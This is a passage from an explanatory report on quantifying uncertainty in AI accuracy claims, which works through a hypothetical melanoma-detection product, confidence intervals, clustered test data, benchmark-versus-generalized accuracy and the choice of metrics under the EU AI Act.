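The gap between the two error bars widens as the test set grows. If the company collected 1,600 melanomas from the same hospitals and again found 93%, the sampling error bar would halve to ±0.013, but the expanded uncertainty would fall only to about ±0.033. With an unlimited number of melanomas, the sampling error bar would vanish and the expanded uncertainty would still be ±0.031, just wide enough to include 0.90. The technician had the same problem with her balance, where more weighings could not make up for an imprecise calibration.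 A company that had drawn up an uncertainty budget would know to spend its money on photographs from more hospitals.

The figure of 0.040 also depends on assumptions. Adding the variances is right only if the components are independent, but hospitals with unusual patients may also have unusual labelling practices. If the label and hospital errors always rose and fell together, U would be about 0.049. Some variation may also be counted twice, since part of the observed difference between hospitals comes from sampling and labelling. If only a few hospitals supplied photographs, the hospital component is poorly known, and a coverage factor of 2 is too small for a 95% interval.

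ISO allows a tester to report a confidence interval when every uncertainty component comes from a Type A evaluation, which uses the scatter of repeated observations. If any component rests partly on judgement, as the one for labels may well do, the result is a coverage interval in the GUM's sense.

### Repeatability and reproducibility

The budget has no row for differences between repeated runs, because the melanoma software always gives the same output for the same photograph. Many other AI systems do not. Metrologists have two terms for how well results agree, which ISO 5725, a standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, explains in terms of what stays the same between tests. Repeatability is the agreement between results when one laboratory tests the same item with the same method, operator and equipment within a short time. Reproducibility is the agreement when different laboratories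 test it by the same method, each with its own operators and equipment. The two are connected by a simple equation:

s_R² = s_r² + s_L²

Here s_r is the standard deviation under repeatability conditions, s_L is the standard deviation between laboratories, and s_R is the reproducibility standard deviation. ISO 5725 also covers intermediate cases, in which one laboratory changes some conditions, such as the operator or the day.

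Running the same version of an AI system again with the same inputs, settings and test software tests repeatability. Changing the prompt wording or the test software within one laboratory tests something between repeatability and reproducibility. Testing full reproducibility requires another laboratory.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so repeated runs can give different answers. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent (a model that carries out programming tasks by itself) attempted 128 tasks four times each in each of two sessions. It succeeded in 103 of 512 runs in the first session and 97 in the second. Most tasks had the same outcome in all eight runs (the agent failed 83 and solved 10), so the estimated standard deviation from run to run was only 1.0 percentage point. The usual binomial formula, which treats all 512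 runs as independent with the same chance of success, gives 1.75 points.

Neither figure describes how the agent would do on a different set of 128 tasks. A rough calculation from the same data puts the standard uncertainty for a new set at about 3 points, because four runs on one task provide much less information about other tasks than one run on each of four tasks. A tester who reported ±1 point would be describing repeatability, but many readers would take it for the uncertainty of the agent's general ability.

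The rule for counting a success can matter more than either. *ISA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about computer instruction sets, includes a group of 36 tasks that the model Gemma-4 31B attempted in three separate runs. On average it solved 17.7 tasks at the first attempt, with a standard deviation of 2.1. Within five attempts it solved 32.0. Both figures are legitimate, but they belong to different measurands, so "accuracy" without the number of attempts is as incomplete as the length of a precision bar without its temperature. (Three runs are also very few. A standard deviation from three readings is itself uncertain by about half.)

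Test software can add variation too, particularly when a second AI model marks the answers. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), an AI judge marked 400 pieces of code five times against fixed lists of criteria. Its verdicts varied less when it used no extra reasoning than when it used a medium amount. In a separate experiment, new criteria were also written each time, so that the results would include variation from both the criteria and the judge. The comparison of reasoning settings did not test which gave more accurate marks, and a judge that made the same mistake every time would still be perfectly repeatable.

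Each of these results comes from a single research group, so none of them measures reproducibility in the full sense. For the melanoma software, one could send the same version and the same 400 photographs to several laboratories. Any disagreement would come from choices such as how each laboratory resized the images. If each laboratory collected and labelled its own photographs, the disagreement would also include sampling, labelling and differences between patients. That would be more expensive but much closer to a test of the whole uncertainty budget. The main change in the 2022 revision of ISO 10576 was to include variation between laboratories in its examples, so an assessor who follows the standard has good reason to ask for evidence of that variation.

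### How much the results vary

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to NIST's draft guidance on benchmark tests of language models, describes a study of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with more than 500 benchmark runs. The researchers ran each task five times, reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, altered data formats and simulated technical faults. An agent given the same task under identical conditions frequently succeeded on one run and failed on another. Agents often coped well with faults such as a service that failed to respond, but rewording the instructions could make them fail.

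*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026; published version, with 15 models and two benchmarks) measures an agent's consistency by averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of successful runs on a task. Suppose one agent always solves the same 70% of the tasks and never solves the rest. Its p is always 1 or 0, so its consistency is 1. Another agent has a 70% chance of success on every task, so its consistency over many runs is (1.4 − 1)², or 0.16. Both have an accuracy of 70%, but the first agent's user can learn which tasks not to give it.

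These measures were not designed for an uncertainty budget, and not all of them fit into one. For prompt wording, Rabanser and colleagues divide the accuracy with reworded prompts by the original accuracy and cap the ratio at 1. An agent that does much better after a rewording therefore gets a perfect score, even though its accuracy depends on the wording. A metrologist would prefer the standard deviation of accuracy across many equivalent wordings, which could be calculated from the same kind of experiment.

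The Princeton University researchers call their findings preliminary, and the models they tested came out between early 2024 and late 2025, so the effect sizes may be out of date. They also report that the guidance on statistical analysis in NIST's draft draws on NIST's Technical Note 1900, a general guide to measurement uncertainty, and names two sources of variation that add together: randomness in the model's answers and the sampling of test items. For the melanoma software, the first is zero and the second is 0.0128, so those two alone would give the narrower error bar. The draft warns that other factors, such as prompt format, may introduce random or systematic variation that the analysis does not capture. The full budget quantifies such factors.

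More recent models still answer inconsistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the researchers required consistent success across repeated runs and variants, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

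Both figures can be accurate because they describe different measurands. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each try will get four in a row right only about 89% of the time, so some of the drop follows from arithmetic. Which score is relevant depends on whether the user needs one right answer or an unbroken series. The percentages don't apply to easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries. But their results do support one of the metrologists' points, that a single score of 97% without a description of the conditions leaves out a good deal that a user needs to know.

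### Whether accuracy has one true value

The most serious difficulty for this view comes from metrology itself. The procedures in JCGM 106 apply only to an item with a single measurable property, which must be defined in enough detail to have an "essentially unique true value". JCGM uses this condition because an item conforms if its true value is within the limit. If the property has several true values, some above the limit and some below, there is no single answer to whether the item conforms.

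In metrology, definitional uncertainty is the uncertainty that results from limited detail in the definition of a measurand. Better instruments cannot reduce it. For example, a steel bar has a range of true lengths if the definition of its length doesn't specify a temperature.

"The sensitivity of the melanoma software" is a loose definition in much the same way. The true value may depend on the software version, the threshold at which it flags a lesion, the camera, the patients' skin colour and how advanced their cancers are. A hospital that sees mostly late, obvious melanomas could get a higher sensitivity than a screening clinic using an identical copy. Perrier lists dependence on context among the main obstacles to measuring AI. He also points out that traditional measurement assumes the property stays fairly stable during measurement, but some AI systems keep learning in use.

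The reply is to define the measurand more narrowly, as metrologists do with the bar. The company could specify version 2.1 of its software at its factory threshold, with photographs from listed cameras, for adults referred by a general practitioner to a dermatology clinic in the EU. The average sensitivity over that population is a single number. It can be hard to estimate, but it is no vaguer than the average boiling point of the oil in a consignment of bottles, which ISO accepts as a characteristic. A software update creates a new measurand, so it requires a new measurement or at least an argument that the old result still applies.

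A narrower definition also changes the budget, because some components no longer count:

| Measurand: sensitivity for … | Components that count | u | Interval at k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| These 400 photographs | Labels | 0.008 | 0.914 to 0.946 |
| Future patients at the hospitals that supplied them | Labels, sampling | 0.015 | 0.900 to 0.960 |
| Future patients at all hospitals that will use the software | Labels, sampling, hospitals | 0.020 | 0.890 to 0.970 |

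The first measurand has the smallest uncertainty and is the least useful to a patient. The second interval begins at 0.8998, just below the requirement. A provider can therefore make its result look more certain by changing the measurand. The metrological view guards against this because the provider must write down the measurand's definition. An assessor can then compare the definition with the intended purpose and reject it if it is too narrow.

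Even a well-defined average may not give a particular user the information they need, because software with an average sensitivity of 0.93 could still fall below 0.90 at one clinic. Engineers handle the equivalent problem with lengths by stating them at a reference temperature of 20 °C. Anyone in a warmer workshop can then work out the local length from the known rate at which steel expands. Nobody has a comparable formula for converting a sensitivity from a reference population to a given clinic. A statistician can reweight the results if the clinic knows how its patients differ in skin colour or stage of disease and the company has reliable figures for each group. The effects of unrecorded differences remain in the hospital component.

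The melanoma software can meet the condition of a single property more easily than a general-purpose chatbot can. Perrier notes that one AI system may beat another at some tasks and lose at others, in which case no single scale of capability can rank them. A provider can declare a separate accuracy for each task, but each figure would need its own measurand and uncertainty budget, and a chatbot has an enormous number of possible tasks. For software with one narrow job, a provider could use existing methods to draw up a budget like the one above.

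## The case for treating a benchmark as a statistical sample

The uncertainty budget for the melanoma software had three rows, but the company can calculate only the sampling row from its test result of 372 hits in 400 photographs. The rows for labels and hospitals need further studies or somebody's judgement. Many statisticians who work on AI evaluation concentrate on the sampling row and treat a benchmark more like an opinion poll than a weighing.

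A pollster has no instrument to calibrate, but a poll of 1,000 people can still be wrong because another 1,000 would have given somewhat different answers. Testing the melanoma software is much the same. The software gives the same output for the same photograph every time, so the company has no noisy readings to average. The result would have been different mainly if other patients had come to the clinics. On this view, the tester should ask, as a pollster would, which population the cases came from, how many there are, and whether some of them are related.

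*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out this approach for language models. Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a "super-population", a much larger, unseen set of questions. The benchmark score then estimates the model's average score over that population, and the tester can use ordinary sampling theory to calculate how far off the estimate is likely to be. The super-population is hypothetical, as Miller acknowledges, and real test sets are often not random draws from any larger population. The calculations below assume a random draw, though that assumption is disputed.

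### The standard error of 372 out of 400

Score each photograph 1 if the software finds the melanoma and 0 if it misses. Suppose the software would find a share p of all the melanomas in the population. A randomly chosen photograph then scores 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p. Its average score is p, and the variance of its score is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)(0 − p)² = p(1 − p)

When n photographs are independent of one another, their variances add, so the number of hits has a variance of n · p(1 − p). Dividing the hits by n to get a share divides the variance by n². The standard deviation of the share, which statisticians call its standard error, is therefore

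SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Nobody knows p, so the tester puts in the observed share:

SE = √(0.93 × 0.07/400) = 0.0128

This is the figure in the sampling row of the budget. The tester can estimate how much results would vary between test sets from a single set of 400 cases, provided the cases are independent.

### Normal, Wilson and exact intervals

The simplest 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed share, because a normal distribution has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. For the melanoma software, the interval is 0.905 to 0.955.

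This normal interval has a flaw. It uses the standard error for a true sensitivity of 0.93, even when the tester wants to know whether the true sensitivity might be 0.90. If it were 0.90, the standard error would be √(0.90 × 0.10/400), or 0.015. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, corrects for this. It contains every value of p that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors from the observed share. Solving for those values gives

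(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p̂ is the observed share and z is 1.96. The result for 372 out of 400 is 0.901 to 0.951. By the normal calculation, 0.90 is 2.35 standard errors below the observed share. By Wilson's it is only 2.00 below, and so barely outside the interval.

The exact interval, published by Clopper and Pearson in 1934, replaces the normal distribution with the binomial, which gives the probability of every possible number of hits. If the true sensitivity were 0.90, the software would find 372 or more of 400 melanomas about 2.4% of the time. The exact interval excludes values of p for which a result at least this high, or at least this low, has a probability below 2.5%, so it also excludes 0.90, though narrowly.

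| Result | Normal | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 372 of 400 | 0.905 to 0.955 | 0.901 to 0.951 | 0.900 to 0.953 |
| 37 of 40 | 0.843 to 1.007 | 0.801 to 0.974 | 0.796 to 0.984 |
| 20 of 20 | 1 to 1 | 0.839 to 1 | 0.832 to 1 |

The choice of formula hardly matters for the full test set unless the requirement is very close to the lower end of the interval, as it is here, but it matters a lot for small groups. The middle row covers 40 melanomas in patients with dark skin, of which the software found 37. The normal interval for this group includes sensitivities above 1, which are impossible. In the last row, the software found every melanoma in a group of 20, and the normal interval has no width because the formula multiplies by the observed share of misses, which is zero. A provider who used the formula without checking the result would report a perfect score on 20 cases with no uncertainty.

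The normal interval relies on the central limit theorem, according to which the average of many independent values approximately follows a normal distribution. To test how intervals perform when there are few questions, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated benchmarks with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They chose the true accuracy at random between 0 and 1 and counted how often each kind of interval contained it. The normal formula's "95%" intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Wilson intervals performed well at every size. The exact interval is safe, but Bowyer and colleagues consider it wider than necessary.

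They also recommend a Bayesian interval. The tester starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely and then updates on the hits and misses. For 372 hits out of 400, the interval agrees with Wilson's to three decimal places. Unlike Wilson's, it is a coverage interval in the metrologists' sense, given the starting assumption.

Miller recommends the normal formula, and Bowyer and colleagues disagree less than the title of their later paper suggests. They accept that the formula works for benchmarks with thousands of questions, and they decline to name a size at which it becomes safe. They argue, mostly on practical grounds, that the better methods take one line of code, so there is little reason to check whether a test set is large enough for the normal formula. This seems right for accuracy by patient group, which the AI Act requires providers to document, since many of those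 groups will be small.

### Photographs of the same patient

All these intervals assume 400 unrelated melanomas. Suppose the 400 photographs came from 100 patients, four from each. If the software misses a patient's melanoma in one photograph, it will probably do worse on the other three, since they show the same skin and perhaps the same lesion. The four photographs therefore contain less information than photographs of four different patients.

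Survey statisticians measure the similarity within such a cluster by the intraclass correlation ρ. It is 0 if photographs of the same patient are no more alike in their results than any others, and 1 if the software always gets all of a patient's photographs right or all of them wrong. In a cluster of m photographs, each with variance σ², the number of hits has a variance of

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

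The first term is the variance for independent photographs, and the second comes from the m(m − 1) ordered pairs within the cluster. Clustering therefore multiplies the variance by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With m = 4 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.3, or 1.9. The 400 photographs therefore carry as much information as 400/1.9, or about 210, independent ones. The standard error rises from 0.0128 to 0.0176, and the normal interval widens to between 0.896 and 0.964. The Wilson interval for 210 cases is 0.887 to 0.957. Both intervals now include 0.90, although the software still found 372 of 400.

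Taking more photographs of the same 100 patients would not help much, and the company would do better to find new patients. Sixteen photographs of each patient would be worth about 290 independent ones, and no number of photographs of these patients could be worth more than 100/0.3, or about 333.

Clustering can matter far more than the choice between Wilson and the normal formula. Miller compared standard errors with and without a correction for clusters, using results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a benchmark that asks many questions about each passage of text, the correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Tripling the standard error is equivalent to discarding almost nine tenths of the questions. On RACE-H, another reading benchmark, the correction raised the standard error by only 10%.

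To apply Miller's correction, the tester takes each pair of results from the same cluster, multiplies their deviations from the overall average, and adds the products to the variance. Pairs that are both right or both wrong increase the variance, and mixed pairs reduce it. The correction does not require a separate estimate of ρ.

This works less well with few clusters. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested the design effect on GSM-Symbolic, a school mathematics benchmark with many variants of each question template. A small language model answered sets of 100 problems. The standard deviation of its score across sets was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. Intervals that ignored the templates were about equally wide in both cases, but the share that contained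 the true score fell from 99% with 100 templates to 51% with 10.

Qiu also asked whether a tester can predict the effect in advance from earlier data. Pilot results gave ρ = 0.74, from which the textbook formula predicted that the standard deviation would grow by a factor of 2.8. It grew by a factor of 3.5. The prediction was too low because the pool of templates was small. Each set with one problem per template used a large part of the pool, so scores on these sets varied less than the formula assumes. A version of the formula that allowed for this predicted 3.5.

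On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, ρ was only about 0.04, and it varied considerably between the AI systems. The value of 0.3 for the melanoma photographs is invented, and a real provider would need to estimate ρ for its own software and patients. An assessor can at least ask for the number of patients, which the provider can state without extra work. The photographs are worth at least that many independent ones.

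### Comparing two systems

In the original case of unrelated photographs, suppose a rival product finds 360 of the same 400 melanomas. Its sensitivity is 0.90, with a normal interval of 0.871 to 0.929. This interval overlaps the first product's interval of 0.905 to 0.955, so a reader might conclude that the test cannot distinguish the two products.

That reading ignores the fact that both products examined the same photographs. Some melanomas are hard for any software, so a test set with an unusual number of them lowers both scores together and has less effect on the difference. Suppose 354 melanomas were found by both products, 18 only by the first and 6 only by the rival. The difference in sensitivity is (18 − 6)/400, or 0.03, and its standard error is

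√([(18 + 6)/400 − 0.03²]/400) = 0.0122

The 95% interval for the difference is about 0.006 to 0.054, which excludes zero. If the two products had examined separate sets of 400, the standard error would have been 0.0197, and the interval would have run from −0.009 to 0.069.

*PaperCritic* (2026) compares a small model that assesses the soundness of research papers with larger models on the same test papers. It uses the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's positive findings that are right) with sensitivity. The small model scored 45.1, with an interval of 39.2 to 50.8, and Claude Opus 5 scored 39.1, with an interval of 34.1 to 44.1. These intervals overlap, but the interval for the paired difference is 0.3 to 11.8, which excludes zero. The result is still rather fragile, because the lower end of that interval is close to zero and the intervals are not adjusted for the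 number of models compared.

Pairing does not help the melanoma company show that it meets a requirement of 0.90, because the requirement is a fixed number, with no results on individual photographs to pair with the company's own. Pairing could help after a software update, when the company wants to know whether the new version is worse than the one it tested before.

### The bootstrap

The standard error of an F1 score has no simple formula, so *PaperCritic* uses the bootstrap, which relies on repeated random draws. For the melanoma software, a computer would draw 400 photographs at random from the test set, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some would appear several times and others not at all. It would calculate the sensitivity on these photographs and repeat the process, say, 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results would form the interval. The software stays the same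 in every repetition, unlike the retrained models in the ISO/IEC draft's example.

For clustered data, the computer has to resample whole patients, each with all of their photographs. *FlyAOC* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents extract facts about fruit-fly genes from scientific papers, likewise computes its intervals by resampling genes, because the facts about one gene are related.

The bootstrap can only reuse the cases in the test set, so if the software found all 20 melanomas in a group, every artificial group would also have a perfect score and the interval would have no width. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow on small test sets, much like intervals based on the normal approximation. Qiu resampled whole templates and found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates but only 85% of the time with 10. For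 a simple proportion of correct answers, Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary, and a Wilson interval is adequate and takes less computing.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

So far the target has been the software's sensitivity in the population the test set was drawn from. A tester might instead want to know only how the software performs on the 400 photographs. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues name these two targets in a February 2026 NIST report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3). Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set.

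The same data give different uncertainties for the two. Miller's framework makes it easy to see why. Call the model's long-run average score on a question x, and the variance of its answers around that average σ². If the tester asks n questions K times each, the two variances are

generalized accuracy: [Var(x) + E(σ²)/K]/n

benchmark accuracy: [E(σ²)/K]/n

where Var(x) is the variance of x between questions and E(σ²) is the average of σ² over questions. Generalized accuracy includes the first term because other questions might have been easier or harder. For benchmark accuracy there are no other questions, so the term disappears.

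Miller uses an example in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Var(x) is then 1/12 and E(σ²) is 1/6. For a benchmark of 400 questions, the standard errors are:

| Runs per question | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.015 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.014 |

Repeated runs eventually determine the model's benchmark accuracy exactly, but its generalized accuracy stays uncertain because the tester still has only 400 questions.

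The melanoma software always gives the same output for a given photograph, so one run is enough to reach the bottom row of the benchmark column. The company has tested every photograph in the set, so its accuracy on the set has no sampling uncertainty. If the labels are right, the benchmark accuracy is exactly 0.93. The standard error for generalized accuracy is still 0.0128.

A formula from survey statistics connects the two cases. If the tester draws n cases without replacement from a finite pool of N, the variance is multiplied by 1 − n/N. Suppose the company had a pool of 1,000 labelled melanomas and tested a random 400. The standard error for sensitivity across the pool would be 0.0128 × √0.6, or 0.0099. If the company tested all 1,000, the standard error would be zero, but only for that pool. Similarly, a count of every ballot in a national election has no sampling error, but it would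 be a poor guide to how another country would vote.

Miller advises against making a language model deterministic to reduce uncertainty. In a true-or-false version of the example, always picking the more likely answer removes the variation between runs but increases the variation between questions, raising Var(x) from 1/12 to 1/4. The standard error for generalized accuracy is then 0.025 no matter how many times the tester repeats the run. If the model samples its answers instead, the standard error is also 0.025 for a single run but falls with repeated runs.

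Generalized accuracy suits conformity assessment better, since the AI Act's wording points to future patients. But generalized accuracy covers only cases *similar to* those in the benchmark, so it takes the benchmark's composition as given. If the 400 photographs include too few early melanomas, so does the imagined population they are drawn from.

### NIST's statistical model

Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks), and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages). They compared three ways of calculating an interval.

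The simple-average method calculates the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by √n. According to NIST's *New Report*, the announcement of the study, this gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy. The intervals are much too wide for benchmark accuracy, because they include uncertainty from sampling questions even though benchmark accuracy concerns a fixed set. A second "regression-free" method treats the two targets separately and uses repeated runs. On GPQA-Diamond, it gave far narrower intervals for benchmark accuracy and somewhat narrower ones for generalized accuracy, while the estimates barely changed. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so an evaluator could conclude that one model was better at the benchmark's questions but not that it was better at questions of that kind.

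The third method, the generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy. A GLMM describes the probability of a correct answer by an equation. In a simple version, for AI model i and question j,

log[pᵢⱼ/(1 − pᵢⱼ)] = aᵢ − dⱼ

where aᵢ is the AI model's ability and dⱼ is the question's difficulty. A model with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 50% chance on one of difficulty 2. The equation is "mixed" because it treats the two quantities differently. Each ability is a fixed number to estimate, whereas the difficulties are random draws from a distribution, usually a normal one. To estimate generalized accuracy, the analyst averages the probability of success over that whole distribution and not just over the questions in the benchmark.

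The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. In the simple version, the difficulties must follow the chosen distribution, the questions must be independent draws from it, and repeated answers to a question must be independent given its difficulty. Each question's difficulty relative to the others must also be the same for every AI model. An analyst can relax some of these conditions with a more complicated equation, such as by adding a term for questions that share a source. NIST says a GLMM quantifies uncertainty more efficiently when it is "well specified", and that analysts can check some of the assumptions against the data. The narrowest interval is not necessarily the best, and a provider whose result is close to a limit would have a motive to choose it.

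The method also gives information that an average does not. The tested models scored roughly 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with questions about small tables and one on logical fallacies. On the table questions, the models were more consistent from run to run, but their accuracy varied more between questions. A user could therefore learn which table questions to avoid, while the models' mistakes on the fallacies were harder to predict. On GPQA-Diamond, the estimated difficulties were only weakly related to those the question writers had assigned. NIST suggests that such estimates can help find faulty questions. A question that every strong model fails may well have a wrong answer in the key.

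The melanoma company could not do much of this alone. Its one product gives one fixed output per photograph, so the company cannot tell whether an error came from a hard photograph or from bad luck. A notified body that had tested a dozen such products on the same photographs would be much better able to tell.

### What researchers report

The basic formulas are not new, but AI researchers often leave them out. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a survey of more than 400 published benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics. *FlyAOC* lists several influential agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench, WebArena and GAIA, that report scores without formal confidence intervals, and attributes this partly to the cost of running agents. Cost is a good reason not to repeat runs, but a weaker reason to omit a Wilson interval, which needs only the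 number of tasks and successes.

Reporting is no better in medical imaging, the melanoma software's field. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) examined papers from MICCAI 2023, a large conference on the subject. More than half gave no measure of uncertainty for their performance figures. Among those that did, confidence intervals appeared in 12% of papers on classification and 1% of papers on segmentation (marking out structures such as tumours in an image), so fewer than 6% of all the papers can have included one. About half of the papers that reported uncertainty gave a standard deviation, but no classification paper calculated it on an independent test set. Many of the people who write a provider's technical documentation will have learned their habits from research papers like these, although a company that follows the FDA's guidance would report an interval.

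Government evaluators are more careful about reporting uncertainty. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) plots several models' success rates at exploiting software flaws, with error bars showing 95% confidence intervals.

NIST is also trying to change general practice with AI 800-2, its guidance on automated benchmark tests. The latest version appears to be the initial public draft, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026, with comments due by 31 March. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, still linked to that draft in July.

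According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors. They should write down beforehand what they want to measure and how they will use the result, and say whether the benchmark measures that directly or is only a proxy. Their claims should not go beyond what the benchmark covers. Princeton University's comment adds that the draft advises evaluators to consider publishing results for individual test items as well as totals. This may be the most useful recommendation for an assessor, who could then check for clusters, compare two products case by case, and calculate any interval the provider left out.

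The guidance is voluntary and covers language models and agents, so it does not apply to the melanoma software. However, none of its statistical recommendations are specific to language.

### The metrologists' reply

A metrologist can answer that all this is already in the GUM. If each of the 400 photographs counts as a reading of 1 or 0 in a Type A evaluation, the standard deviation s is 0.2555, and dividing by √400 gives 0.0128. This is the binomial standard error, except for a negligible difference that arises because the GUM divides by n − 1 when calculating s. The GUM also has extra terms for correlated inputs, the same problem that the design effect addresses. NIST's draft on benchmarks draws on a general guide to measurement uncertainty as well.

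The arithmetic is the same, but the photographs are not quite the repeated readings that the GUM describes. A technician who weighs an object repeatedly gets scatter around a single mass, whereas the 400 photographs show 400 different melanomas, and the scatter between them is a real feature of the population. Sampling theory therefore draws attention to details that someone thinking about instruments could easily overlook, such as how the company recruited the patients and how many photographs it took of each. A tester who treated 400 photographs of 100 patients as 400 independent readings would do the Type A arithmetic correctly but report an interval that was much too narrow.

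The two approaches can also be combined. With four photographs per patient and ρ = 0.3, the variance in the sampling row of the budget rises from 0.000163 to 0.000309, and its share of the total from 41% to 57%. The expanded uncertainty rises from 0.040 to about 0.047. A survey statistician could treat the hospital row as sampling error too, since patients at one hospital form a cluster just as photographs of one patient do. If the company had chosen its hospitals at random from all those that will use the software, differences between them would be sampling error, and the company could estimate its size from the test results.

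Label errors are harder to treat as sampling error. If a dermatologist has mislabelled some harmless moles as melanomas, the software's correct decisions on them count as misses. A larger sample labelled the same way will contain the same proportion of these errors, so the interval will narrow around a sensitivity that is too low.

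## The case that an interval cannot show accuracy to be appropriate

Metrologists and statisticians may disagree about how wide the melanoma company's interval should be, but both assume that sensitivity is the right metric and 0.90 the right requirement. The AI Act asks for an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and some researchers in law and computer science think the hardest part of showing this comes before anyone calculates an interval. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, a provider has to choose which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them, and what score is good enough. They call these choices "techno-normative" because each is partly technical and partly a judgement about which errors and harms are acceptable. A different choice can change the result by far more than the width of the interval.

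### Choosing a metric

The skin cancer app with "99.8% accuracy" is DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics. Hospitals in England use it to sort photographs of suspicious lesions. The figure comes from a 2025 Associated Press news item, *AI skin cancer detection app claims 99.8% accuracy rate*, whose full headline adds "in ruling out cancer".

The 99.8% is probably not accuracy at all but negative predictive value, the share of lesions cleared by a test that really are clear. NHS England's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024) reports that value for DERM, with the counts behind it. Of 33,693 lesions, 835 were melanomas. The counts make it possible to compare DERM with imaginary software that never reports melanoma:

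| | DERM | Never reports melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found, of 835 | 776 | 0 |
| False alarms, of 32,858 other lesions | 5,973 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 82.1% | 97.5% |
| Sensitivity | 92.9% | 0% |
| Negative predictive value | 99.8% | 97.5% |

By accuracy, the useless software beats DERM by 15 percentage points. Sampling error can't explain the gap, since the normal 95% intervals are 81.7% to 82.5% for DERM and 97.4% to 97.7% for its rival. The explanation is class imbalance, meaning that one kind of case is much rarer than the other. If a share p of the lesions are melanomas, then

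accuracy = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × specificity

Software that never reports melanoma has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1. Its accuracy is therefore 1 − p, where p is the prevalence of melanoma, and increases as the disease becomes rarer.

Negative predictive value ranks the two correctly here, but for software that never reports melanoma it is also 1 − p, so it rises as the disease becomes rarer. NHS England allowed for this by comparing DERM with dermatologists in studies where melanoma was about equally common.

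Accuracy also treats a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe one way to correct this by multiplying the penalty for one kind of error by a factor U. If a missed melanoma counts U times as much as a false alarm, DERM's total penalty is 59U + 5,973, and the useless software's is 835U. DERM does better only if U is above 5,973/776, or about 7.7. At the other extreme, a hospital could send every lesion to a dermatologist. Assuming the dermatologists missed nothing, this would do better than DERM if U were above 26,885/59, or about 456.

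So the case for DERM depends on a missed melanoma being worse than about 8 false alarms but not worse than about 456. Most people would probably accept the lower figure readily, but the upper one is harder to accept. A larger sample would only make the two break-even points more precise. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that some ethicists would reject any value of U, because choosing one assumes that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service.

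### Balancing metrics

A provider who reports several metrics has to decide whether to combine them. DERM's precision was 776/6,749, or 11.5%, so most of its melanoma reports were false alarms. Combined with its sensitivity, this gives an F1 score of about 0.20. A clinic that saw only this score could not distinguish DERM from software with the precision and sensitivity swapped, which would find only 96 of the 835 melanomas.

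Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues therefore see advantages in reporting metrics separately, though the provider then has to decide how good each one must be. Improving one metric often worsens another. The Hospitalist describes a skin cancer system that recognised 75% of benign lesions, fewer than an earlier version did, and the system's researchers thought its higher sensitivity might explain the drop.

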